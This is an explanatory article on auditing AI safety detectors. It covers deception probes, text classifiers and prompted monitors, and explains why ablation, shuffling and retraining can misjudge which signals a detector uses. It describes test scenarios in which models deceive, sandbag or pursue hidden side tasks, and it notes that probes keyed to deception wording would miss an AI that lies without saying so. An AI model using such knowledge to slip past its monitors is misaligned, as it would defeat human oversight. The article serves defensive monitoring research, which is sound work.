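# Why feature ablation can mislead about what AI safety detectors rely on

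## What is a safety detector, and what does it mean for it to rely on a signal?

A safety detector is a classifier that flags misbehavior or harmful content by an AI system. This system is called the *monitored model*, and it is nearly always a large language model. The detector takes in a conversation, or the numbers the monitored model computed during it, and outputs a score. If the score is high enough, the operator can block the answer, send it to a slower but better check, or ask a person to review it. Some detectors flag users seeking help with cyberattacks or weapons. Others flag sabotage by AI agents that write code, or deception, where the monitored model misleads the people it works for.

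Large developers now run such detectors in their products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the detectors Google uses against cyberattack requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists detectors that monitor two of the three GPT-5.6 models and can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

A signal is any property of the text or of the model's internal numbers that a detector could use. An operator cannot tell from a good test score which signals a detector depends on, so auditors often remove one signal and check whether accuracy falls, a method called ablation. The size of the fall is a poor guide to what the detector relies on, because signals overlap and the detector can use one in place of another. Many different detectors also fit the same data equally well but can behave very differently once conditions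 change, so what an auditor learns about one may not hold for another.

### Three kinds of detector

The detector that takes the least preparation is a language model with instructions. The operator appends the conversation to a fixed prompt that describes what to look for, and a program extracts the verdict from the model's reply. Kramár and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and two other models from the same family. This approach can be expensive, because a monitor as capable as the model it monitors could double the bill.

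A trained text classifier learns from labelled examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built theirs by replacing a language model's last layer, which picks the next word, with one that gives a single score, then training the whole model on the examples. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained versions of Claude Haiku, a small language model, as text classifiers for Anthropic, using synthetic conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

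Prompted models and text classifiers work from text. A *probe* works from *activations*, the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Running a probe takes almost no extra compute, because the probe is tiny and the monitored model has to compute its activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a million times less compute than language-model monitors.

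Activations can also carry information that the text lacks. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one was lying, but the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor could not use the text to tell which. A probe, in this case a small neural network, caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

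Probes and text-based detectors make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues used all three kinds of detector to flag "high-stakes" conversations, which could lead to significant harm. They found that combining a probe with a language model that performed worse still beat using the probe alone, which suggests that the two rely on partly different signals. The system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* takes advantage of this by using a probe to screen all traffic and sending any exchange it flags to a probe and a text classifier working together.

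### From activations to an alarm

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer each token has its own activation vector, typically thousands of numbers long. To build a linear probe, the simplest and most common sort, a developer picks a layer somewhere in the middle and learns one weight for each number in the vector. The score is the weights times the activations, plus a constant:

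*score* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

For example, a vector of three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and a constant of −0.5, gets a score of 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. The sigmoid function converts this score into a number between 0 and 1, here about 0.65, which the developer can read as a rough probability. A training method called logistic regression adjusts the weights and the constant to bring these probabilities as close as possible to the labels, 1 for deceptive or harmful and 0 for neither. To score a whole conversation, the most basic probe that Kramár and colleagues describe averages the scores of all its tokens.

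The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score increases as the activations move along it. People who speak of a model's "deception direction" may mean only the weights of a probe that separated some deceptive examples from some honest ones.

The detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. With a higher threshold, fewer harmless conversations trip the detector, but it misses more bad ones. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless conversations that trip it. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their text classifiers so that about 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot exchanges, would trip them. Rates this low matter because misbehavior is rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are deceptive. A detector that catches 95% of them at a false positive rate of 1% raises 95 correct alarms and about 10,000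 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Anthropic can use a looser threshold at the first stage of its system because a false alarm there leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

The usual measure of a detector's quality is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two deceptive answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

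A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few cases at a threshold that keeps false positives acceptably low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behavior by AI agents, a linear probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs at a 2% false positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%. This can happen when a few harmless examples score very high. They barely change the AUROC, but keeping them below the threshold can mean setting it above the scores of most real cases. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues built caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model. This complicates an audit because an ablation could leave AUROC almost unchanged and still greatly reduce the share of cases caught at the threshold in use.

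### A probe for deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could catch a capable model, Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, deceiving on purpose. They tried two training sets, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and one of responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

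*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the contrasting instructions work. Each pair of examples uses the same factual statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. In one example, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other, a deceptive person. The researchers write the statement in as the model's answer, so the answer is identical in both. They drop its last five tokens to keep the probe from learning whether the statement turns out to be true or false. They then train a logistic regression to tell, from the activations on the remaining tokens, which prompt came before.

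The training set therefore contains no actual deception. The researchers hope that the instruction alone puts the model into something like the internal state it has when it does deceive. In one test, the model plays a trading bot that has traded on an insider tip, against company policy, and must account for the trade to its boss. In another, it deliberately underperforms in a safety evaluation, and in a third it plays a dishonest car salesman. Across the evaluation datasets, the probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on chat unrelated to deception, it detected 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this insufficient as a robust defense, and noted that the probe sometimes fired on the topic of deception when there was no intent to deceive.

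Newer probes are used on harder material. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe on about 153,000 transcripts. It detected agents pursuing a hidden side task in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated work environments, with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw only the agents' actions.

Even when a probe scores this well, what it relies on matters, because in use it will meet situations that the tests didn't cover. In the training pairs, the prompt that tells the model to deceive also contains the word "deceptive" and gives the model a villain's role. A probe that tracked either the word or the role could separate the pairs as well as one that tracked intent, and the difference would show only later. If it tracks role-play, it will flag a novelist's drafting session and miss an assistant that lies without playing a role. If it tracks talk of deception, it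 will flag a lecture on fraud.

The good test results do not rule this out, because several of the tests also give the model a role to play. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is unclear whether the model in the insider-trading test is deceiving its overseer or playing a character called Alpha, as instructed. They raise a similar worry about models that write out their deceptive plans before acting. A detector that responds to explicit wording about deception does as well on such examples as one that responds to the deception itself.

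When conditions change, detectors can fail badly. Natarajan and colleagues applied the same instruction-pair recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, and got an AUROC of 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The probe did worse than guessing because it tended to score honest answers above lies. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. An auditor who knew what these probes relied on would have had a fair chance of predicting the failures, which were hard to foresee from the test scores alone.

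### Four questions inside "which features matter?"

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) treats "which features matter?" as several related questions. A feature can change a fitted model's output, improve the best prediction that any model of that type could make, or cause the outcome, and it can do one of these without the others. For safety detectors, we need to separate four questions. Our example is a text classifier that flags requests for help with building bombs, and the signal is the word "bomb".

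To test whether a trained detector uses the word, we can replace it with a neutral one in the test requests, leave the detector unchanged, and check whether its scores change. If they do, this detector uses the word, even if other detectors don't. A detector's *fixed-detector reliance* on a signal is how much its errors increase when someone scrambles the signal without retraining anything.

A signal's *retraining importance* is how much the error grows when we remove the signal from all the training data and train a new classifier. It measures how much another detector would need the signal. If we remove the word "bomb", the new classifier may do just as well, because people who want a bomb also mention fuses and blast radius. Retraining importance can therefore be zero for a word that the original classifier relies on heavily. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), a statistics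 paper, calls the original classifier's reliance "model reliance" and retraining importance "algorithm reliance".

Some signals are part of what the label means, and others are not. The word "bomb" is not part of what makes a request harmful, since a history of the Blitz uses it often and someone with bad intentions can avoid it. This follows from what the developer means by a harmful request, so no experiment on the classifier could establish it. Research groups define deception differently. Smith and colleagues define it as an attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome, which makes intent part of the label. Hollinsworth and colleagues define it as a statement that the model believes to be false, so a true but misleading answer does not count. A probe that ignored intent would be defective under the first definition but not the second.

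*Does the monitored model's own behavior depend on it?* One can test this by removing the word from a request that the monitored model refused and seeing whether the model now helps. The detector plays no part in this experiment. The same question applies to directions in the model's activations. A direction that reveals deception may help to produce the lie, or it may be what Smith and colleagues call a side product. They compare this to stress in people, which interrogators can exploit because liars tend to be stressed, although a person can lie without it. Calming a liar down would remove the interrogator's evidence but not the lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports similar cases in language models, where success at detecting deception did not match success at controlling it.

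An ablation can answer at most one of these questions, depending on where the auditor removes the signal. Scrambling the signal in the input to a finished detector tests whether that detector uses it. Removing it before training a new detector tests whether detectors can do without it, and erasing it inside the monitored model as it runs tests how the signal affects that model's behavior. No ablation can determine what the label means, so someone has to decide that before measuring anything.

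## Why can removing a signal leave accuracy unchanged when the detector uses it?

Removing a signal can leave accuracy unchanged because another signal carries the same information. For instance, if an auditor removes the word "deceptive" from the instruction pairs used to train a probe, the probe can still separate the pairs by the villain's role. Sometimes the finished detector already gives weight to both signals, and either is enough for a correct verdict. In other cases the auditor trains a new detector without the signal, and it learns to use the remaining one. Which of these can happen depends on how the auditor removes the signal. Shuffling, a common method, can also make a useless signal look important.

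### Four ways to remove a signal

The quickest way to remove a signal is to set it to a constant, such as zero or its average over the dataset, in every test example. The auditor then reruns the trained detector and measures how much its error increases.

Shuffling randomly reassigns the signal's values among the test conversations, while each conversation keeps its own label and other signals. The signal's range and average stay the same, but it loses its connection to both the label and the other signals.

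Conditional shuffling preserves that second connection by exchanging values only between examples that agree on the other signals. If a detector reads the length of a request and the number of technical terms in it, the auditor swaps a long request's term count only with that of another long request. Exact matches are rare when there are many signals, so in practice the auditor predicts the tested signal from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors.

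Retraining means training a new detector in the same way on data without the signal, then comparing its error with the original detector's. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) also describe a variant that shuffles the signal in the training data instead of deleting it, so that both detectors have the same number of inputs.

There are many more variants. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares 80 methods, 68 of them new, that differ in how they remove a feature, which model behavior they track and how they summarize the result. The choice often depends on how long a method takes to run. Pinterest needs daily scores for the features of its recommender systems. Retraining once per feature would take far too long, so its monitoring tool, described in *FORTE* (2026), overwrites features with fixed null values or shuffles them. Pinterest uses online A/B tests to validate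 removing a feature.

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici give fixed-detector reliance a formula, under the name model reliance. Take two examples at random, and give the second one the signal value of the first while it keeps its own label and everything else. The detector's expected error on such hybrids is the *switched error*. Model reliance compares it with the ordinary error:

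*model reliance* = *switched error* / *ordinary error*

A value of 2 means that scrambling the signal doubles the error, and a value of 1 means that the error does not change. The value can fall below 1, for instance when a detector treats a signal as a sign of harm but in the data it indicates innocence. To estimate the error after scrambling, an auditor can pair every example with the signal value of every other example or, with a large dataset, split the data in half and swap the signal values between the halves.

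The same quantity has a difference form:

*model reliance (difference)* = *switched error* − *ordinary error*

The ratio and the difference can give very different impressions. If scrambling a signal reduces a detector to guessing, its error rises to 50%. The ratio is then 50 for a detector that started at 1% error and 10 for one that started at 5%, although the differences are close, at 49 and 45 points. The ratio is undefined for a detector that started with no errors, because it would divide by zero.

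Both forms describe a single detector, but retraining without the signal produces a second one. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici point out that algorithm reliance, which compares the two, therefore does not measure how much either one relies on the signal. The original detector may depend on the signal completely even though the retrained one has never seen it.

### Two signals with the same information

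A small example shows how far these methods can disagree. Let the label *Y* be +1 for a deceptive conversation and −1 for an honest one, with equal numbers of each. Signal *A* tracks the intent to deceive, and signal *B* tracks explicit wording about deception. In the training data both always equal *Y*. The detector computes

*score* = *wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*

with a weight *w* somewhere between 0 and 1, and flags the conversation if the score is positive. Every detector of this kind is right 100% of the time, on the training data and on any test data from the same source.

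Retraining without only one of the signals, *A* or *B*, leaves accuracy unchanged because the new detector can use the other. Zeroing only one also leaves accuracy unchanged, because the score shrinks but keeps the right sign. The score is (1 − *w*)*B* with *A* at zero and *wA* with *B* at zero. Accuracy falls to chance only when the auditor zeroes both signals, which makes the score 0 for every conversation. An auditor who removed the signals one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the detector uses no others.

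Shuffling gives a different result, which depends on the weight. After the auditor shuffles *A*, it matches the label by chance in half the conversations, and the detector gets those right. In the other half, *A* moves the score the wrong way by *w*, while *B* moves it the right way by 1 − *w*. If *w* = 0.51, *A* outweighs *B* (0.51 against 0.49), so the detector gets that half wrong and accuracy falls by 50 percentage points. Accuracy doesn't change if *w* = 0.49, because *B* then outweighs *A* whenever *A* is wrong.

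The weights of these two detectors are almost the same, but when the signals disagree the larger weight always wins. In effect the first detector reads only *A* and the second reads only *B*. No test score can reveal this while the two signals always agree. Suppose that later they stop agreeing: models learn to deceive without discussing it, and honest conversations discuss fraud, so that *B* becomes random. The first detector stays perfect and the second drops to 50%. Zeroing and retraining had given both detectors the same clean result, while shuffling showed which one would fail. (Statisticians would place both in one *Rashomon set*, a set of models that predict about equally well.)

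The change is abrupt here because the signals take only two values. With graded signals, the detector's reliance shifts gradually from one signal to the other as the weights change.

Zeroing can also do damage that the usual metrics don't show. Suppose the operator sets the alarm threshold at 0.6 rather than 0, to keep false positives down. Before the ablation, every deceptive conversation scores 1 and every honest one −1, so the detector catches every deceptive conversation. With *A* at zero and *w* = 0.51, deceptive conversations score 0.49 and honest ones −0.49. The AUROC is still 1 because every deceptive conversation scores above every honest one, but the detector catches nothing because no score reaches 0.6. The operator could fix this by lowering the threshold, but if the signal disappeared while the detector was in use, the threshold would stay at 0.6 until somebody noticed.

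Replacing *A* with zero and replacing it with its average can also give different results. The average is zero in the balanced data above, but real misbehavior is rare. If one conversation in a hundred is deceptive, the average of *A* is −0.98. Setting *A* to that value in the first detector gives every deceptive conversation a score of 0.51 × (−0.98) + 0.49, or about −0.01. Because this is below zero, the detector misses all of them, yet its accuracy falls only from 100% to 99%.

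The same pattern turns up in real data. In *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification*, Sadeghi and Karami (2026) trained classifiers on 3.65 million objects to tell stars, galaxies and quasars apart. One infrared color ranked third of 25 features when four measures of importance were averaged. But removing it from a set of twelve features only lowered the classifier's macro-F1, an accuracy-like score averaged over the three classes, from 0.9828 to 0.9826. Removing it from a set of six lowered the score by 0.0024, twelve times as much. Sadeghi and Karami explain that the size of the drop depends on whether another color, which shares one of its two measurements, is available to replace it. They would treat both drops as only indicative because they are so small.

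They also shuffled features in groups. Three features were versions of a single quantity, an object's apparent size. Shuffling the three one at a time lowered macro-F1 by 0.0007 in total, while shuffling them together lowered it by 0.0021. In a model without redshift, the strongest feature, shuffling them together lowered it by 0.1422. The group had looked almost worthless because redshift provided the same information. The larger drop shows how heavily the second model relies on size, but two of the three features were transformations of the raw radius, and adding such features to the raw data brought no measurable gain once the colors were present.

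### When signals overlap only in part

Most signals are not exact copies of each other. Suppose now that a detector predicts a graded quantity, such as how severe the harm from a request would be, and that

*Y* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + *noise*

where *X*₁ and *X*₂ each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is *r*. The best detector simply adds the two signals. The measure of error is the average squared difference between prediction and truth.

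If we retrain without *X*₁, the new detector can still use *X*₂ to estimate it. The best linear estimate of *X*₁ is *rX*₂, so the new detector predicts (1 + *r*)*X*₂. It loses only the part of *X*₁ that *X*₂ cannot predict. The variance of that part is 1 − *r*², which adds 0.0975 to the squared error at *r* = 0.95.

If we instead shuffle *X*₁ and keep the old detector, each prediction is off by the difference between the true value of *X*₁ and a random one. These two values are independent and each has variance 1, so their squared difference averages 2. Shuffling therefore adds 2 to the squared error, whatever the correlation. At *r* = 0.95, this is about twenty times the increase from retraining without *X*₁. Setting *X*₁ to its average adds 1, and conditional shuffling adds 2(1 − *r*²), which is 0.195 at the same correlation.

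All four numbers are correct and describe the same signal and the same starting detector. The two signals together account for a variance of 2 + 2*r*, or 3.9, in the outcome. The importance of *X*₁ is one fortieth of that when measured by retraining and about half when measured by shuffling.

Hooker and Mentch prove the general version for linear models fitted by least squares. Shuffling a feature increases the squared error by twice the feature's squared coefficient times its variance, so the score doesn't depend on correlation with other features. Retraining without the feature increases the error by the squared coefficient times only the variance that the other features leave unexplained. When features are independent, the two scores differ only by a factor of two, so they rank features in the same order. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023)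 similarly states that the two approaches may agree qualitatively when features are independent but estimate different things when features are correlated, and that which is preferable may be open to debate.

One remedy is to remove overlapping signals together. Retraining without both *X*₁ and *X*₂ adds 3.9 to the error, while removing each separately adds a total of 0.195. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable diagnostic they know of for this problem is to remove or shuffle pairs of signals together and then retrain. This soon requires a lot of computation, because a thousand signals make 499,500 pairs. And if three signals carry the same information, removing any two still leaves accuracy unchanged. The auditor therefore needs some idea in advance of which signals to group. Sadeghi and Karami, for example, grouped features by their physical meaning.

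### How shuffling creates impossible inputs

Shuffling revealed the difference between the two detectors in the *A* and *B* example only by showing them conversations in which *A* and *B* disagree, which the data did not contain. In general, shuffling can create combinations of features that never occur in the data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a medical model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. When pregnancy status is shuffled, the test of its importance involves pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born.

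A model has to extrapolate on such inputs, because its training data contained no examples like them. Hooker and Mentch tested the effect of this in a simulation with ten features and a known formula, in which the first five features had equal effects. When all features were independent, shuffling gave sensible scores, and linear models, neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees) ranked the features in the same order. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked them too high in the neural networks and forests. They came above the other three features with the same effect, and often above a feature whose true effect was 20% larger. The linear models were not affected, because a straight line continues unchanged outside the data.

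In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended only on *x*₁, but *x*₂ was correlated with *x*₁. Almost all training points therefore have both features high or both low. When one feature is high and the other low, each tree in the forest has almost no training points to learn from, so it uses a prediction learned where both were high or both were low, and that prediction may depend on *x*₂. Shuffling *x*₂ creates many test points with these rare combinations, so *x*₂ appears important although it has no effect on the outcome.

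Borgonovo and colleagues found a more extreme case when they fitted a linear regression to Boston house prices and included products of pairs of features. Shuffling the feature ZN added about 220 to the squared error. The variance of the prices is only about 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled data than predicting the average price for every house would. With a conditional shuffle that keeps new points close to the data, the increase was only about 0.72. Ordinary shuffling had little effect of this kind on a random forest trained on the same data, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

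Their conditional shuffle first converts each feature to a bell-curve scale by rank, so that the lowest value in the data becomes the lowest on the new scale. It then predicts the feature being tested from all the others, shuffles the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions, and converts the result to the original scale. This last step keeps every value within the range of the data. The new points follow the same distribution as the old ones if the dependence between features is correctly described by a Gaussian copula, a standard model of how features vary together. In Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature formula, the true conditional score of each of the first two features drops from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. The method came close to the true values for linear models and neural networks.

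Shuffling can also give a high score to a signal that has nothing to do with the label. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which *X*₂ is an exact copy of *X*₁, neither is related to *Y*, and the model predicts *X*₁ − *X*₂. On unshuffled data the two terms cancel, so the model always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction. Shuffling *X*₁ breaks the cancellation and raises the squared error from 1 to 3. Training produced a similar cancellation in one of the paper's simulations, where a linear model with interaction terms learned 0.36*x*₁ − 0.36*x*₂ from two nearly identical features that were irrelevant to the outcome.

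The score of 2 in the copied-feature case reflects a real property of the model, which does compute with *X*₁. If the copy ever stopped matching the original, the model's predictions would get worse by about that much. This can be what an auditor of a safety detector wants to know, because an attacker may produce combinations of signals that the training data never contained. But shuffling also produces combinations that no attacker or change of conditions could bring about, such as a three-word request containing forty technical terms. When a high score comes mostly from inputs like that, the auditor learns little from it about how the detector will behave in use. An auditor can check for this by looking at the shuffled examples or, as Borgonovo and colleagues did, by comparing the range of the model's predictions before and after the shuffle.

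Conditional shuffling avoids impossible inputs, but it brings back the original problem. In the *A* and *B* example, every conversation with *B* = +1 also has *A* = +1. Shuffling *A* among those conversations changes nothing, so the conditional score of *A* is zero in both detectors, including the one that reads only *A*.

### How to divide the credit for shared information

Whether a redundant signal's zero importance score is a defect depends on what the auditor wants to know. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) requires a feature's importance to collapse when the feature becomes redundant, and faults ordinary shuffling for violating that requirement. The requirement is reasonable for deciding which signals to collect, since a redundant signal is not worth collecting. But an auditor who wants to know what a detector will do when two signals no longer agree needs a score that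 ignores redundancy.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) show in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that, with ideal models and squared error, retraining without a signal increases the error exactly half as much as conditionally shuffling it does, as with the 0.0975 and 0.195 above. Both increases measure how uncertain the best prediction from all the signals remains when every signal except that one is known. When two signals are identical, that uncertainty is zero for both, however strongly the outcome depends on them.

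*Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, can split the shared part between the signals. The auditor starts with no signals, adds them one at a time in every possible order, and credits each signal with its average gain in accuracy. In the *A* and *B* example, an auditor who retrains the detector at each step starts at 50% accuracy. Whichever signal comes first adds 50 points and the other adds none, so each gets 25. With ten identical signals, each would get 5. The number of combinations doubles with every additional signal and passes a million at twenty, so practical versions use random samples.

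With a finished detector, the auditor must choose values to replace the signals that have not yet joined. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) prefer in principle to use values that are plausible given the signals already present. Two perfectly correlated signals then always get equal credit, and a signal can get credit even if the model does not use it. Both detectors in the example would give 25 points to *A* and 25 to *B*. Using shuffled values instead gives 50 points to *A* and none to *B* in the first detector, and the reverse in the second. In practice, Covert and colleagues use shuffled values because this takes less computation, and they note that the scores then reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in the signals less.

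Shapley scores that use shuffled values are also computed from impossible inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues applied SHAP, a popular method that computes Shapley values for single predictions, to their linear model of Boston prices. For a house with a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, SHAP attributed 448 to the local tax rate. One of the predictions used to calculate this score was about −1,000.

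*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (Janssen, Guan and Robeva, 2023) proposes a measure that gives each signal full credit for the information it shares with others, instead of dividing that credit. It removes from the other signals everything that depends on the signal of interest, then measures how much that signal adds to what remains. In the example, removing *A* from *B* leaves nothing, so *A* gets the full 50 points. *B* also gets 50, as would any further copy. The scores intentionally add up to more than the total accuracy available, because the measure is meant to explain relationships in the data, and a second copy of a signal does not make the first any less related to the outcome.

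For the two detectors, the methods assign these numbers of accuracy points to *A* and *B*:

| Method | *w* = 0.51 (reads *A*) | *w* = 0.49 (reads *B*) | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing one signal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Whether this detector still decides correctly with the signal held at zero |
| Retraining without it | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Whether a new detector could do without the signal |
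| Conditional shuffling | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Whether this detector uses information that only this signal has |
| Shuffling | 50 and 0 | 0 and 50 | Whether this detector's accuracy depends on the signal |
| Shapley, shuffled values | 50 and 0 | 0 and 50 | How this detector's accuracy divides among its inputs |
| Shapley, plausible values or retraining | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 | How to share out the information in the data |
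| Ultra-marginal importance | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | Whether the signal is related to the label at all |

Only the two methods that shuffle unconditionally can distinguish the detectors. Ewald and colleagues similarly note that no single score can show both whether a feature is related to the outcome in the data and whether it adds information beyond the other features. They also warn against treating a score of zero as proof that a feature is irrelevant, because the model may have failed to learn the connection.

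Du and colleagues recently proposed disentangled importance, which aims to credit overlapping signals without retraining or impossible inputs. It transforms the signals into statistically independent factors, measures the importance of each factor, and assigns that importance back to the original signals according to how strongly each one varies with the factor. In the regression example, *X*₁ and *X*₂ would each get half of the 3.9 that they jointly explain, instead of the 0.0975 that retraining gives. The result depends on how the independent factors are constructed. In an example with two identical signals, Du and colleagues use one factor for the shared content, and each signal gets full credit. They stress that such a score does not show that a signal is indispensable. The score also describes the best possible prediction from the data rather than any particular detector, so an auditor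 could not use it to determine whether the detector in use has *w* = 0.51 or *w* = 0.49.

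## How much can equally accurate detectors differ in what they rely on?

In the *A* and *B* example, the data could not determine which signal a detector would read. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this kind of ambiguity the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Suppose an analyst wants the best linear model that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting models predict almost as well as the best one but differ in which variables appear to matter. The effect was one of Breiman's reasons for arguing that statisticians trusted too much in models that assume a particular process behind the data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes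 from it that an analyst could not determine which model generated the data.

Breiman suggested combining many good models into one. But Fisher, Rudin and Dominici point out that many different combinations may also fit equally well. They propose studying all the good models at once.

### The range of reliance among good models

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* defines the *Rashomon set* as every model in a chosen class that satisfies

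*error of the model* ≤ *error of the reference model* + *tolerance*

The analyst chooses the class, the reference model and the tolerance. The class could be all linear probes on one layer of the monitored model. The reference model sets the standard of accuracy and can be one already in use, such as the production probe. If the class contains a better model, the set is larger than it would be with that model as the reference, and it still includes every model that would have qualified. The tolerance is the extra error the analyst will accept.

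*Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a signal among the models in this set. If even the lowest value is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the signal. If even the highest value is low, no good model depends on it much, and a developer can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the range is wide and starts near zero, one good detector could depend on the signal while an equally good one ignores it.

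We can work out the interval exactly in the *A* and *B* example, measuring error as the squared difference between label and score. Every detector's score equals the label, so the error is 0 for every *w*. After the auditor shuffles *A*, the score differs from the label by *w* times the difference between the label and a random value of *A*. That difference is 0 in half the conversations and 2 or −2 in the other half, so its square averages 2, and shuffling *A* adds 2*w*² to the error. Likewise, shuffling *B* adds 2(1 − *w*)².

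| *w* | Error added by shuffling *A* | Error added by shuffling *B* | Error added by shuffling both as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Reliance on *A* or on *B* therefore ranges from 0 to 2 across detectors with identical errors. Retraining without *A* adds no error, because *B* is enough. Reliance on *A* and *B* together is 2 for every detector, so the data show that a good detector needs at least one of the two signals.

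The example also shows that retraining importance gives information about the bottom of the interval but none about the top. A detector retrained without *A* is a member of the class, with a weight of zero on *A*. If its error is within the tolerance, it belongs to the Rashomon set, and the interval reaches down to zero. If its error is higher, every detector in the set usually has to rely on *A* to some extent. The top of the interval is what matters to an auditor who fears that the detector in use depends on the wrong signal.

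### Why nearly redundant signals allow large differences

Real signals rarely match perfectly, so the weights are not completely free. For linear models with squared error, we can calculate how much freedom remains. Return to the detector that predicts the severity of harm from *X*₁ and *X*₂, two signals with variance 1 and correlation *r*. The best weights are 1 and 1. Change them by *a* and *b*, and every score changes by *aX*₁ + *bX*₂. The errors of the best model are uncorrelated with both signals, since otherwise different weights would predict better. The extra squared error is therefore just the average square of the change in score:

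*extra error* = *a*² + 2*rab* + *b*²

The Rashomon set contains every pair of changes for which this is no larger than the tolerance. On a graph of the two weights, these pairs fill an ellipse centered on the best weights. At *r* = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, a developer can raise both weights by the same amount only up to 0.05 before the model leaves the set. The developer can raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount up to 0.71, because the two changes almost cancel on the training data. The ellipse is about 14 times as long as it is wide.

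With more signals, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid. Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, express it as a quadratic inequality that depends on the data only through averages of products of the variables. Let β be a model's list of weights, β₀ the best list, and *S* the second-moment matrix, a table with the average product of every pair of signals in the training data. The Rashomon set is

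(β − β₀)ᵀ *S* (β − β₀) ≤ *tolerance*

Now suppose that conditions change and the signals move by a list of amounts *d*. A model's score changes by βᵀ*d*, so its response differs from the best model's by (β − β₀)ᵀ*d*. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the largest difference that any member of the set can have:

*largest difference in response* = √(*tolerance* × *d*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*d*)

When the signals average zero, √(*d*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*d*) is the size of the shift in standard deviations of the training data, accounting for correlations between the signals. Good models can differ widely in their response to a shift only when it is unusually large by this measure.

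In the two-signal case, suppose both signals rise by 1. Their sum, *X*₁ + *X*₂, has a standard deviation of about 2, so this is a shift of about one standard deviation, and good models' responses differ from the best model's by at most 0.10. Now suppose *X*₁ rises by 1 and *X*₂ falls by 1. The difference between the signals has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so changing it by 2 is a shift of 14 standard deviations. The best model's score stays the same because its equal weights cancel the two changes, but other good models' scores can rise or fall by as much as 1.41. If *X*₁ tracks intent to deceive and *X*₂ tracks wording about deception, the second shift happens when an AI system deceives without discussing it.

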